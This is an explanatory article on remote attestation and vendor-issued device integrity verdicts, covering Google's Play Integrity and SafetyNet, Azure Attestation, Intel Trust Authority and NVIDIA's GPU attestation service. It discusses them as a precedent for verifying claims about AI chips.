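# Vendor-issued device integrity verdicts as a precedent for attesting properties of AI chips

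## What a device integrity verdict is

A device integrity verdict is a short signed statement about the condition of a phone, a server or a chip, such as "meets device integrity" or "up to date". The service that issues it collects detailed measurements from the device, compares them with values its operator trusts, and passes on the conclusion. Google issues such verdicts for Android phones. Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA issue them for servers and for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Using these verdicts, a bank can refuse a payment from a phone with altered software, and a company can withhold the key to its data until it has verified what a rented server is running.

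The general technique is remote attestation, in which a device uses a signing key it holds to prove facts about its hardware and software to someone elsewhere. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gave the field a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. It names the roles that any attestation scheme has to fill but doesn't prescribe a protocol.

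| Role | Who usually fills it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device | Evidence: a signed bundle of measurements |
| Endorser | The manufacturer | A certificate vouching for the device's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The manufacturer or software vendor | Reference values: measurements it declares good |
| Verifier | A checking service | The verdict ("attestation result" in the RFC) |
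| Verifier owner | Whoever administers that service | Rules for judging evidence |
| Relying party | A bank's server, a key store, a regulator | The decision to act or refuse |
| Relying party owner | Whoever administers the relying party | Rules for acting on verdicts |

A vendor that issues verdicts on its own products can be the endorser, reference value provider, verifier and verifier owner. The relying party then has only one signature to check, and has to trust the vendor in all four roles.

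### One check from start to finish

Suppose a customer's phone sends a bank's server a payment to approve. By then, the manufacturer has already given the phone a private signing key in the factory and issued a certificate for the matching public key. With each software release, it has also published reference values for measurements of that software. A measurement is either a version number or a cryptographic hash of a piece of code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes.

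The phone took its measurements when it last started. Code in read-only memory computed the hash of the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader did the same for the core of the operating system. Because each layer records the next one before handing over control, malicious code arrives too late to falsify the record about itself. Many PCs and servers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, describe the rule by which a TPM register takes in each new measurement, where H is the hash function:

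new register value = H(old register value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every component that loaded and the order in which they loaded. This procedure guarantees that bad code leaves a trace, but it does not stop the code from running.

When the payment arrives, the bank's server sends the phone a nonce, an unpredictable number used only for this check. (In the RFC's worked example, the verifier generates the nonce and the bank passes it along.) The phone signs its measurements together with the nonce to produce the evidence, which the bank forwards to the verifier without interpreting it. The verifier follows the certificates from the phone's key back to the manufacturer, checks that they have not been revoked, verifies the signature, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values. It may accept any value in a set or range, such as every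 patch level after a certain date.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, describes a GPU's evidence as a signed report with 64 records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. If a record does not match the values NVIDIA allows, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

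The verifier then signs its verdict and returns it to the bank. The verdict can be a yes or no, or a longer list of claims. Both the evidence and the verdict have standard formats. *TrustMee* (2026) describes the Entity Attestation Token, which can carry evidence, and a variant that adds the verifier's appraisal. The bank checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules. For example, it might let a phone with an old patch level show a balance but not transfer money. The verifier therefore judges the evidence and the bank judges the verdict, and different people may write the rules for each.

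Birkholz and colleagues call this sequence the background-check model because the bank makes enquiries about the phone, much as an employer does about an applicant. In their passport model, the phone sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives the verdict, and presents it to the bank and perhaps later to other relying parties. The bank therefore never handles the evidence, whereas in the background-check model it forwards the evidence and can read it unless the phone has encrypted it for the verifier.

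### Freshness

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record a phone's evidence before compromising the phone, then send that recording in response to later checks.

A matching nonce proves that the signature is newer than the nonce. It does not prove that the measurements are. A phone that last started nine days ago will put today's nonce on nine-day-old measurements, and the signature will be perfectly valid. For this reason Birkholz and colleagues have the verifier add two intervals and compare the sum with a limit that it has set:

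(time of check − time nonce sent) + (time evidence made − time measured) < limit

The verifier's clock measures the interval in the left-hand bracket, and the device's clock measures the one in the right-hand bracket. The clocks therefore don't need to agree, but the verifier has to trust the device to report its own interval correctly. For the phone in the example, the sum is nine days and perhaps two seconds. If someone broke into the running phone yesterday, the start-up measurements would not show it.

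A signed timestamp can replace the nonce if the device has a trustworthy clock. Many trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software, do not have one. Alternatively, a distributor can broadcast an identifier for the current period, which devices include in their evidence. The relying party must also decide how old a verdict it will accept. Reusing a verdict saves work but gives the device more time to change unnoticed. No scheme eliminates this risk, because a device can change immediately after it signs. Nonce handling is also easy to get wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a nonce-handling flaw in an open-source verifier.

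### Exact hashes or a property

The bank could compare the hashes itself, without a separate verifier. It would then see exactly what each phone runs, but it would need a current list of every hash it accepts. The alternative is property attestation, in which the verifier converts the measurements into a statement such as "runs software that the manufacturer approved". The relying party receives that statement and does not learn which software the phone runs.

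*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) proposed that a device should prove the properties it offers instead of its exact configuration. A trusted third party would certify which configurations have which properties. Poritz and colleagues at IBM made much the same proposal that year.

One of their reasons was upkeep. An update changes the hash of whatever it touches, even if it changes nothing the bank cares about, so a list of exact hashes goes out of date with every release from every manufacturer. Combining hashes makes upkeep harder. For example, if a machine has ten components, each with three acceptable versions, the checker needs 30 hashes when the evidence lists the components separately. If one TPM register combines all ten in a fixed order, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acceptable values, and the checker needs either all of them or a log from the machine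 that lets it recompute the register's value.

The other reason is secrecy. Exact hashes reveal which firmware a device runs, so an attacker who sees them can learn whether it has a known vulnerability without probing the device. An unusual configuration may also help to identify the device's owner. Both papers from 2004 also raise the commercial concern that a film distributor that can see exact configurations can shut out Linux, or any rival's product, however secure it is.

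Neither reason always applies. Poritz and colleagues acknowledge that exact hashes work well inside a company whose managed machines share a handful of configurations, where there may be nothing to hide from the checker. A property can also reveal more than it appears to. If only one firmware release currently counts as "up to date", that verdict reveals which release the device runs. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this kind of inference.

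A relying party that accepts a property instead of hashes has to trust the translator, which still sees the full configuration and whose mapping from hashes to properties the relying party cannot check. It gives up less when the firmware is closed-source, because someone with neither the source code nor the finished program learns from a matching hash only that "something with this digest" is running, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*, and has to trust the supplier about everything else. Imamura proposes running automated audits of the secret code inside a TEE, which then signs the result together with the code's hash. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, and auditing a GPU's firmware this way would be a much larger job.

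### Three questions behind one verdict

A single word such as "pass" can conceal three different questions:

1. Is the evidence authentic?
2. Does it meet the verifier's criterion?
3. Does that criterion match what the relying party wants to know?

Authenticity depends mostly on cryptography, which requires a genuine key, a valid signature and the right nonce. It also depends on the hardware, since anyone who extracts the signing key can forge evidence that passes every cryptographic check. Software can then mechanically compare authentic evidence with the criterion. Existing services separate these two checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for a valid signature, a matching nonce and matching measurements, along with an overall true or false. It also lists the exact driver and firmware versions, so an NVIDIA verdict in this form is not a pure property. Microsoft's Azure Attestation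 also validates the evidence and checks its compliance with a customer's policy in separate steps.

No field in a token can show whether the criterion is the right one. Birkholz and colleagues speak of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and that qualification matters. In their example, a company wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network. Every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer may pass the integrity check, but passing doesn't show that the company owns it. Imamura identifies the same limit in audits. A clean result from fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs, shows only that nothing broke during that run. A developer might also run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Imamura advises the relying party to prescribe the audits it requires rather than simply accept whatever arrives.

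This mismatch causes the two kinds of error that matter most for the rest of the subject. A false rejection occurs when a device has the property the relying party cares about but fails the check, and a false acceptance occurs when a device lacks that property but passes. Suppose the bank wants to know whether malware can read a customer's password, and the verifier checks whether the phone runs software its manufacturer approved. If a careful owner has installed a well-maintained alternative operating system, the phone is falsely rejected even though it has no malware. A phone running four-year-old approved software, with many vulnerabilities that an attacker has since exploited, is falsely accepted. The verifier applied its criterion correctly in both cases.

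So nobody can count these errors without first saying who is relying on the verdict and for what. The careful owner's phone is a false rejection for the bank, but the same "fail" may be correct for a film distributor worried that owners with full control of their phones will copy its films. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because people disagree about which outcome is positive. Many call a wrongly rejected device a false positive, while Birkholz and colleagues use "false negative" for good evidence that a verifier wrongly discards as stale.

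### Why overseers of AI chips are interested

A regulator or treaty partner who wants to oversee AI chips faces much the same conflict as the bank, with more at stake on both sides. The overseer wants to confirm a claim, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. The chips' owner does not want to expose model weights, training data or the exact firmware, and may regard the overseer as a rival. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes verification as confirming claims about the use of computing power without necessarily seeing proprietary details. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips could sign certificates about how they produced a model or its outputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that attest to their own location, perhaps revealing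 only the general area, without an inspector having to reach them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a dedicated processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to check claims about a chip's use while protecting privacy. All of these proposals need someone to turn low-level facts into a statement that the overseer can act on. The commercial services already do this, but for customers who mostly want the check to succeed. Ansari judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before it could withstand an adversary such as a state that physically holds the chips.

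## How Google turns phone measurements into labels

Google's verdicts on Android phones are close to pure property attestation. A bank's server receives labels such as "meets device integrity", but normally not the phone's Android build or the measurements behind the label. Google reported in February 2026 that apps make over 20 billion of these checks a day. Most apps make none, however. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) found no trace of the service or its predecessor in about 90% of the 125,421 Android apps it searched.

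### SafetyNet, the first version

Before Google offered such a service, developers who wanted to keep their apps off altered phones had to write the checks themselves. An app might look for su, a program that gives its user root access (full administrative control of the phone). *SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) points out that an attacker who can modify the app can remove the check, because the check is part of the app.

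The SafetyNet Attestation API moved the check out of the app. Google launched it in March 2015, according to *10 things you might be doing wrong when using the SafetyNet Attestation* (Rodriguez, 2017), a post on Google's developer blog, though MacDonald and Herwig give the year as 2017. Google has since retired it, but its design explains a good deal about the current API.

The bank's server started a check by sending a nonce to the bank's app. The app passed the nonce to Google Play services, a set of Google background programs that run on the phone separately from the app. Play services examined the phone's hardware and software and sent its findings to Google's servers. The servers compared the findings with reference data for approved devices, signed the result and returned it to the phone. The app then forwarded the signed result to the bank, as in the passport model.

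The bank's server then had to follow the certificates back to Google, verify the signature, and compare the nonce, the time and the app's identity with what it expected. Developers often got these checks wrong. Google also advised them to build the nonce from details of the action they wanted to protect. Using every detail of a purchase, for example, makes the reply valid only for that purchase, whereas an attacker can reuse the reply for anything a user does if the nonce depends only on the username.

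*SafetyNet attestation, a building block for anti-abuse* (Basu, Benko and colleagues, 2017) shows a sample of the signed reply, which contained two yes-or-no fields about the phone. The original field, basicIntegrity, was true unless Google found signs of tampering, such as root access, or found that the device was not a physical phone. Google later added a stricter field, ctsProfileMatch, which was true only if the phone matched a model that had passed Android's Compatibility Test Suite (CTS) and that Google had certified.

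An ordinary certified phone therefore scored true on both fields, and an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, scored false on both. Many phones scored true on basicIntegrity but false on ctsProfileMatch. These could include a phone with an unlocked bootloader (which lets the owner start software the manufacturer never signed), a phone running an alternative operating system without root access, and an unmodified phone whose manufacturer had never applied for Google's certification. The bank got the same pair of values for all three. Phones running beta versions of Android, including those in Google's own beta programme, also failed ctsProfileMatch.

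Two optional fields gave the bank a little more information. One suggested a remedy, such as locking the bootloader. The other, evaluationType, showed whether Google had used hardware-backed security features or only its usual measurements and reference data. Even with these fields, Rodriguez calls the result a spot check. A phone that passes now may have failed an hour ago, and a fraudster can own an uncompromised phone.

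### Play Integrity and its two kinds of request

Google introduced the replacement, the Play Integrity API, in February 2022. Its reply also covers the app and the user's account, including whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes and whether the user got it there. Google encrypts the reply as well as signing it. The phone still sends the reply to the bank, but the bank usually has to ask Google to decrypt it.

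Developers can choose between two kinds of request. In a classic request, as Google's *Make a classic API request* sets it out, a bank protecting a transfer would proceed like this:

1. The bank's server generates an unpredictable value, records it and sends it to the app.
2. The app combines that value with the details of the transfer, computes a hash of the two, and passes the hash to Play Integrity as the nonce.
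3. Google computes a new verdict, places the nonce inside it, and returns it to the app signed and encrypted.
4. The app sends the transfer request and the encrypted verdict to the bank.
5. The bank's server has Google decrypt the verdict, or does so itself with keys it has downloaded from Google.
6. The server recomputes the hash from the request it received. It also confirms that the unpredictable value is on its record and that nobody has used it before.

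The last step prevents two attacks. Suppose an attacker on the network changes a £50 transfer to £5,000. The hash of the altered request no longer matches the nonce, so the server rejects it. If the attacker instead resends an exact copy of the £50 request, the hash still matches, so the server can reject the copy only if the bank has kept a record that the value was already used.

A classic request usually takes a few seconds, and Google recommends it only for occasional, valuable actions. The standard request, which Google added in July 2023, is faster because the app prepares for it in advance. When the app opens, it contacts Google, and Google Play stores part of the attestation information on the phone. When the customer taps "send", the app supplies a hash of the customer's request and receives an encrypted token within a few hundred milliseconds. The bank's server forwards the token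 to Google, reads the decrypted verdict and compares the hash with its own.

Google handles replay protection for standard requests. If someone repeatedly submits the same token for decryption, Google clears the verdict by removing the device labels and changing the app and account fields to "unevaluated". Google's *Make a standard API request* says only that this stops a token from being reused "many times", without giving a number. The request hash doesn't rule out a repeat either, because two identical transfers have identical hashes. A bank that could not tolerate a single repeat would need to include a unique transaction number in the request and check it.

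The faster standard request can also return less fresh verdicts, because it may draw on checks from the last warm-up, whereas a classic request recomputes every verdict. The reply gives the time when the app requested the token but not the age of the stored checks. Of the two intervals that Birkholz and colleagues add together, the bank can measure how long the token took to arrive but not how old the measurements were when Google Play issued it. The app can refresh the stored checks by warming up again.

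### Key attestation

The most important evidence behind today's labels comes from Android key attestation. Android 7.0 introduced it for the narrower purpose of proving that a cryptographic key is held in secure hardware. Until then, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, Android's key-storage software had accepted whatever the hardware's driver reported without checking it.

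To produce an attestation, software on the phone requests a new key pair and supplies a challenge, which works like a nonce. The phone's TEE, or a separate security chip if it has one, creates the keys and issues a certificate for the public key, signed with an attestation key that chains back to a root certificate held by Google. The certificate includes a record of how the phone started. According to A-SIT Plus, an Austrian company that publishes software for checking these records, the main contents are whether the bootloader was locked, whether the operating system passed its signature check at start-up, which key verified it, and the patch levels of the operating system, the boot software and the vendor's software.

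The verifier checks the certificates and confirms that secure hardware produced the record. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes these checks for developers who want to make them without Play Integrity. These developers see the boot key and patch levels and can decide which to accept, so they don't need Google to turn the measurements into labels. Google still vouches for the attestation keys, and it recommends Play Integrity to most developers because it handles the differences between devices.

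Google vouches for every phone's keys, so it could use them to track phones. Newer phones fetch their attestation keys over the internet, and Google says it has divided the work between servers to prevent such tracking. According to the Android Developers Blog (2022), the server that verifies a phone's identity does not see the attestation keys the phone requests, so Google cannot link the two. This protection depends on Google running its servers as it describes.

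### What each label requires

Play Integrity has three main device labels, which Google writes as MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY, MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY and MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY. On phones with Android 13 or later, the hardware evidence has to establish the following:

| Condition | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation chains to a root provided by Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bootloader is locked | No | Yes | Yes |
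| Operating system is a certified manufacturer image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every partition has had a security update in the last year | No | No | Yes |

A phone receives every label whose conditions it meets. The strong label's conditions cover all partitions, which are separate areas of storage for different parts of the system, because a phone can have a recent Android patch while its vendor's code is years out of date.

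"Certified" covers more than security. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security and permissions model, and shipped with Play Protect, Google's malware scanner. A phone with a locked bootloader and an independent operating system such as GrapheneOS does not get the device label because the system is not a certified manufacturer's image. A manufacturer's image that is old can still get the label, which has no limit on software age.

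A phone can get the basic label with an unlocked bootloader, an unverified operating system and root access, provided that key attestation works. Under SafetyNet, Google treated root access as a reason to fail basicIntegrity, so developers who assumed the new label meant the same thing would admit phones they used to reject. Google says the label indicates that the check took place on a physical Android device, but the label cannot guarantee that the device isn't running the check on behalf of a virtual one.

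"Strong" currently has two meanings, depending on the phone's Android version. On Android 12 and earlier, the label requires hardware-backed proof that the phone started correctly, but not a recent update. A phone last patched in 2022 and still on Android 12 can earn the strong label, while an Android 14 phone with patches 13 months old cannot. Google's *Integrity verdicts* recommends that developers also request the phone's Android version, an optional field, and apply different rules to old and new phones. This solves the problem but reveals one more fact about the phone.

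By default, the bank receives either the device label or no label. It has to opt in to the other two, and on Android 13 and later it gets them only if Google Play installed or updated the app. A strong label may therefore be missing because of where the customer got the app rather than because of the phone's patches.

These definitions have applied to all developers since May 2025 and do not appear to have changed during 2026. Google's documentation still gave them in March 2026. When Feng (2026), in *I/O 2026*, presented Google Play's new features in May, the only change to Play Integrity was a faster warm-up. Google did introduce a new version of the root certificate that the labels depend on in February 2026. Since 10 April, phones that fetch their keys online have used only the new root, according to the Android reference site Bayton. Developers who check key attestation themselves had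 to add it to their lists. Those who rely on Play Integrity did not need to do anything, as Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, had told them in advance.

### Fewer signals, and verdicts without hardware evidence

Google says that relying on key attestation reduces the device signals its servers collect and evaluate by about 90% (Elliott, 2024, *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*). The figure applies to the default verdict on Android 13 and later; the optional labels and fields need additional signals. Such a reduction is plausible because one record signed by secure hardware can replace many software observations, which a compromised operating system could falsify.

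The reduction's effect on privacy is harder to judge because Google has not published the lists of signals before and after the change or explained how it counts them. The signals that remain could be the most revealing ones. An attestation record with a boot key and three patch levels still describes the phone's software quite precisely. Google now needs fewer facts about the phone to produce a verdict, but it still needs some that the bank never sees.

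When hardware evidence is unavailable, Google can fall back on other signals and issue a temporary device verdict. It does not disclose which signals it uses, how long such a verdict lasts or how reliable it is. Elliott and Lynch say only that Google Play automatically mitigates "key-related issues and outages". With this fallback, a fault in the supply of attestation keys need not lock thousands of bank customers with uncompromised phones out of their accounts.

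The bank, however, cannot recognise a temporary verdict. SafetyNet's evaluationType field distinguished hardware-backed results from ordinary ones, but the documented Play Integrity verdict format has no equivalent. On Android 13 and later, Google defines the device label as hardware-backed proof of a locked bootloader and a certified system. With the fallback, a phone may carry that label when no such proof exists, so a bank relying on the definition alone would overestimate what it knows about the phone.

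Google may also change a phone's verdict in the other direction when it sees excessive activity or evidence that someone has compromised a key. These are sensible responses to attacks, but they make a label depend on Google's judgement at the time as well as on the published conditions.

### Four phones, one banking app

Suppose that four customers open the same banking app and the bank makes a classic request for each. The three physical phones run Android 13 or later, Google Play installed the app on them, and their key attestation works. The bank would receive these labels:

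| Customer's device | By default | With the optional labels |
|---|---|---|
| Certified phone, patched last month | Device | Basic, device, strong |
| Certified phone, last patched 18 months ago | Device | Basic, device |
| Unlocked phone with a modified system | None | Basic |
| Emulator | None | None |

With the default response, the bank cannot distinguish the first phone from the second, or the third phone from the emulator. (Google has a separate label for approved emulators, but it applies to apps released for Google Play Games on PC.) The optional labels distinguish all four devices, but the bank still has unanswered questions about each one.

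The first phone gets the best possible result, and so would a phone last patched 11 months ago. The label is based on a record made at start-up, so it misses any later break-in, and the device labels don't cover the other apps on the phone. A scammer may have persuaded the customer to install a program that controls the screen, which is why Google offers optional fields for risky apps and known malware. The malware field helps only if Play Protect recognises the malware.

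For the second phone, the missing strong label shows that some partition has gone without a security update for more than a year. The bank doesn't learn which partition, or whether the gap is 13 months or four years. It also can't tell whether the customer has been ignoring updates or the manufacturer has stopped issuing them. If the manufacturer has stopped, the customer's only remedy is to buy another phone. Elliott advises developers to have a fallback for users without the strong label.

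The third phone might belong to the careful owner described earlier or to a fraudster with root access, since both get the basic label. It might also be relaying requests for a virtual device elsewhere, an attack called proxying. Binding the verdict to one transfer stops an attacker from attaching it to a different transfer, but the attacker can still use a relaying phone to request a verdict for their own transfer.

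A trustworthy phone can get the same empty response as the emulator. Google warns that a classic check can fail and return no labels when the connection is unstable or the phone is overloaded. A standard request also returns an empty device field if someone has submitted its token too often. The bank should therefore retry, waiting longer each time, before it treats the customer as an attacker.

The bank decides how to respond to each verdict, and Play Integrity itself doesn't block anyone. Elliott and Lynch advise developers to collect verdicts without enforcing them at first, and to compare them with their own records of abuse. This is a practical way to check whether Google's criterion matches what the bank cares about, at least where the bank later learns which customers were fraudsters.

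There is little public evidence on that match. Elliott and Lynch report that apps using Play's integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But developers who adopt these features may differ from those who don't, and MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps calling Play Integrity also use other defences. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the verdicts, and it doesn't measure how many honest customers apps turned away because of them.

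## How Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA issue verdicts on servers and GPUs

On a server, a verdict often determines whether a key store releases a decryption key. Suppose a company wants to run an AI model it trained on a machine it rents from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The company encrypts the model, uploads it, and keeps the key in a key store. The key store releases the key only after a verifier confirms that the machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory Microsoft's staff and other customers cannot read.

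Some TEEs, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolate a single program in what Intel calls an enclave. Others, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolate a whole virtual machine (VM), including the operating system. Customers can move existing software into these confidential VMs without rewriting it. In each case the processor signs the evidence, which Intel calls a quote.

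The verdicts on these machines are much more detailed than Google's labels. The relying party gets a signed token with dozens of claims, such as version numbers and hashes, plus one or two claims that summarise the rest. The extra detail makes the verdict easier to check but less private.

### Azure Attestation

Azure Attestation is Microsoft's verifier. Microsoft says that, for an SGX enclave, the service checks that the quote's signature chains back to Intel and that the quote meets Azure's security baseline, a minimum standard for the processor's patches. It also applies the customer's policy, if there is one.

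Microsoft's *Claim sets* includes an example of such a policy, which permits a token only if debugging is off and the enclave's author is the one the customer expects. Debugging must be off because a debugger can read an enclave's memory.

A customer can identify the enclave's code by its exact hash or by a hash of the author's public key. Microsoft recommends the author's key because the exact hash changes with every trivial edit, which is the upkeep problem that Poritz and colleagues described in 2004. The cost is that the customer then accepts anything the author has ever signed, including old releases with known flaws. A careful policy therefore adds a minimum security version number, which the author raises after fixing a vulnerability:

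debugging off AND author's key = expected key AND security version ≥ minimum

The token includes a hash of the policy, so a relying party can confirm which rules the service applied. The token is valid for eight hours, and customers cannot change that. Tokens based on TPM evidence instead last a day by default and up to a year if the policy allows it.

The consequences of failing a check depend on the product. Each time an AMD confidential VM starts, the processor's report on the VM's firmware goes to Azure Attestation, and the resulting token releases the keys that unlock the VM's disk. According to Microsoft, this happens automatically, and a VM that fails the check does not start. For VMs with Azure's "trusted launch", Azure Attestation checks start-up measurements periodically, and a failure only produces a security alert.

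The important claim in Microsoft's token is x-ms-compliance-status, which is set to "azure-compliant-cvm" when the machine is a compliant Azure confidential VM. Like a Google label, this claim summarizes many measurements in one phrase that Microsoft defines, but the rest of the token includes the details behind it. Microsoft's sample token lists the operating system (Ubuntu 20.04), the version numbers of the processor's microcode and firmware, a hash of the software that the VM started with, and the VM's unique identifier.

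### A key-release policy, line by line

The company attaches a release policy to its key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key store. Microsoft's guide includes this example, shown here with the web address replaced by a description:

| Line of the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| version: 1.0.0 | Gives the version of the policy format |
| anyOf | Treats the rules inside as alternatives, so that a token has to satisfy only one (this policy has only one) |
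| authority: Azure's shared attestation service for West Europe | Requires a token from this verifier; Key Vault compares the address with the token's issuer field |
| allOf | Requires the token to meet every condition below |
| x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type equals sevsnpvm | Requires a genuine AMD processor running SEV-SNP |
| x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status equals azure-compliant-cvm | Requires Microsoft's judgement that the VM is a compliant confidential VM |

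The prefix in the last two lines is needed because the sample token has two claims called x-ms-attestation-type. The outer one has the value "azurevm", and the one inside the x-ms-isolation-tee object has the value "sevsnpvm". Without the prefix, Key Vault would read the outer value and reject a machine that should pass.

To get the key, the VM goes through these steps:

1. A program in the VM sends the hardware's report to Azure Attestation and receives the signed token.
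2. The VM obtains a separate access token, which proves that it is the machine to which the company gave permission to request the key.
3. The VM sends both tokens to Key Vault.
4. Key Vault compares the attestation token with the release policy.
5. Key Vault takes a public key from the attestation token, encrypts the company's key with it, and returns the result.

Only the VM holds the private key that can undo that encryption, so an eavesdropper cannot use the reply. This works only if the public key came from the TEE. In the SGX version, the enclave creates the key pair and puts a hash of the public key in a field of the quote, which the hardware signs. Azure Attestation recomputes the hash before copying the public key into the token.

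The policy doesn't identify the company's VM or the software inside it. A stranger's confidential VM would satisfy both conditions if it got its token from the same regional service. The access token in step 2 keeps the stranger out, but that is ordinary account security rather than attestation. The example from Birkholz and colleagues has the same gap, since a healthy laptop need not be one the company owns.

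Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes stricter policies. One requires a particular VM identifier, and another requires a hash of the configuration for the customer's containers (packaged programs). The page also shows how easily a policy can differ from its author's description. Microsoft describes one example as checking an enclave's author or its exact hash, but the policy's allOf condition requires both. Another example tests whether a version number is greater than 1, although Microsoft's step-by-step guide says Key Vault can only test whether values are equal.

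The policy also sets no age limit of its own. If someone breaks into the VM seven hours after the check, the token will still be valid for another hour. Whoever administers the key can also change the release policy later, because it is not marked as immutable in the guide's sample key.

### Intel Trust Authority

A company that uses Azure Attestation relies on Microsoft to judge Microsoft's own servers. Intel offers an alternative, Intel Trust Authority, which it describes as a neutral third party. The service checks machines in several clouds and on customers' own premises, including some with AMD processors. It has been generally available since September 2023, except to customers in China. Since June 2025 it has been free for users of Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud. It is independent of the cloud provider, but Intel is still judging its own product when the machine has an Intel processor.

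The service collects a quote, verifies the signatures, evaluates any policies the customer has chosen, and issues a token. Customers write the policies in Rego, a rule language. A typical policy defaults to "no match" and lists the conditions that produce a match. It can test the date of the processor's patches or the presence of particular Intel security advisories, since hardware owners install updates on different schedules. Policies can also check the initial contents of Google's TDX machines against reference values that come from Google and update automatically.

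According to Intel (2025), its service by default returns a signed token even if the machine fails a policy, and lists the policies in two fields, policy_ids_matched and policy_ids_unmatched. Since April 2024, a request can set the PolicyMustMatch option to true, and Intel then issues a token only if the machine satisfies every policy named in the request.

If the company's policy forbids debugging and someone starts the VM in debug mode, Intel by default still signs a token, which lists the policy as unmatched. A key store that checks Intel's signature but doesn't read that field would release the model's key to a machine whose memory is open to inspection. The default is reasonable for a monitoring system, which needs a record of failures, but it is risky for anyone who assumes that a valid token means the VM passed. That assumption is much safer in Azure Attestation, where a policy can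 block the token.

PolicyMustMatch doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is part of the request, which the machine being checked often sends. An attacker who controls that machine could leave the option out. The request may also name no policies, which leaves the unmatched list empty. The key store should therefore look for its own policy's identifier in the matched list, and refuse the key if it isn't there.

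### NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service

NVIDIA's service issues verdicts on GPUs. The driver, the software that operates the GPU from the server, collects the GPU's signed report and a chain of certificates for the key that signed it. The verifier first checks the certificates, signature and nonce.

The verifier then needs reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. There is one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier fetches the two manifests for the GPU's driver and VBIOS versions, verifies their signatures, and confirms that they don't both give an active value for the same record. If the measurements in the report match those in the manifests, the verifier records success in a claim called "measres".

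NVIDIA may have revoked any of these certificates since issuing it, for example because someone extracted a key. The verifier therefore uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask a server whether each certificate's current status is good, revoked or unknown. These queries have their own nonce so that nobody can replay an old "good" response. In a sample token from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate expires on the last day of the year 9999, so in practice only revocation can end trust in that GPU's key. The certificates for the manifests expire in 2027.

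NVIDIA returns the result as a bundle containing an overall token with the summary and a separate token with the details of each GPU or network switch. The overall token contains a hash of each detailed token, so nobody can replace one of them unnoticed. The overall token's main claim, x-nvidia-overall-att-result, has the value true or false.

When the overall result is false, the relying party needs the detailed results to see what failed. In Intel's example with two GPUs, the first passes every check, while the second has a valid signature but measurements that fail the comparison. The overall result is false, but the relying party can look up which GPU failed and take only that one offline. It may not learn exactly what differed, however. In version 1 of the format, NVIDIA provided a claim that could list the mismatched records with their expected and actual values, but the lists of claims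 for versions 2 and 3 no longer include it.

Each GPU's token also includes a unique device number that identifies it, along with its software versions. NVIDIA says it collects the GPU's unique identity and the requester's IP address to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. NVIDIA's service can therefore link an individual GPU to the IP address from which a request about it came, which an overseer might find useful and the GPU's owner might not want.

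### One verdict for a processor and its GPUs

A GPU verdict alone is not enough to protect the company's model, because the model passes through the server's processor on its way to the GPU. The confidential VM on that processor sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the VM can read the model before it gets there. Intel therefore recommends composite attestation, in which one verdict covers the VM and up to eight GPUs.

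Software in the VM collects the processor's quote and the GPUs' reports and sends both to Intel Trust Authority. Intel verifies the quote itself but forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA returns a token, and Intel checks the certificate behind it, places its contents inside a larger token and signs that token. If NVIDIA doesn't answer, Intel issues no token. Intel's signature on the GPU section therefore shows only that the result came from NVIDIA, so it gives a relying party that distrusts NVIDIA no further assurance about the GPUs.

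Customers can also have Intel use a local copy of the GPU verifier instead of sending the reports to NVIDIA's attestation service. The local verifier still gets its manifests and certificate statuses from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA continues to define what a good GPU is.

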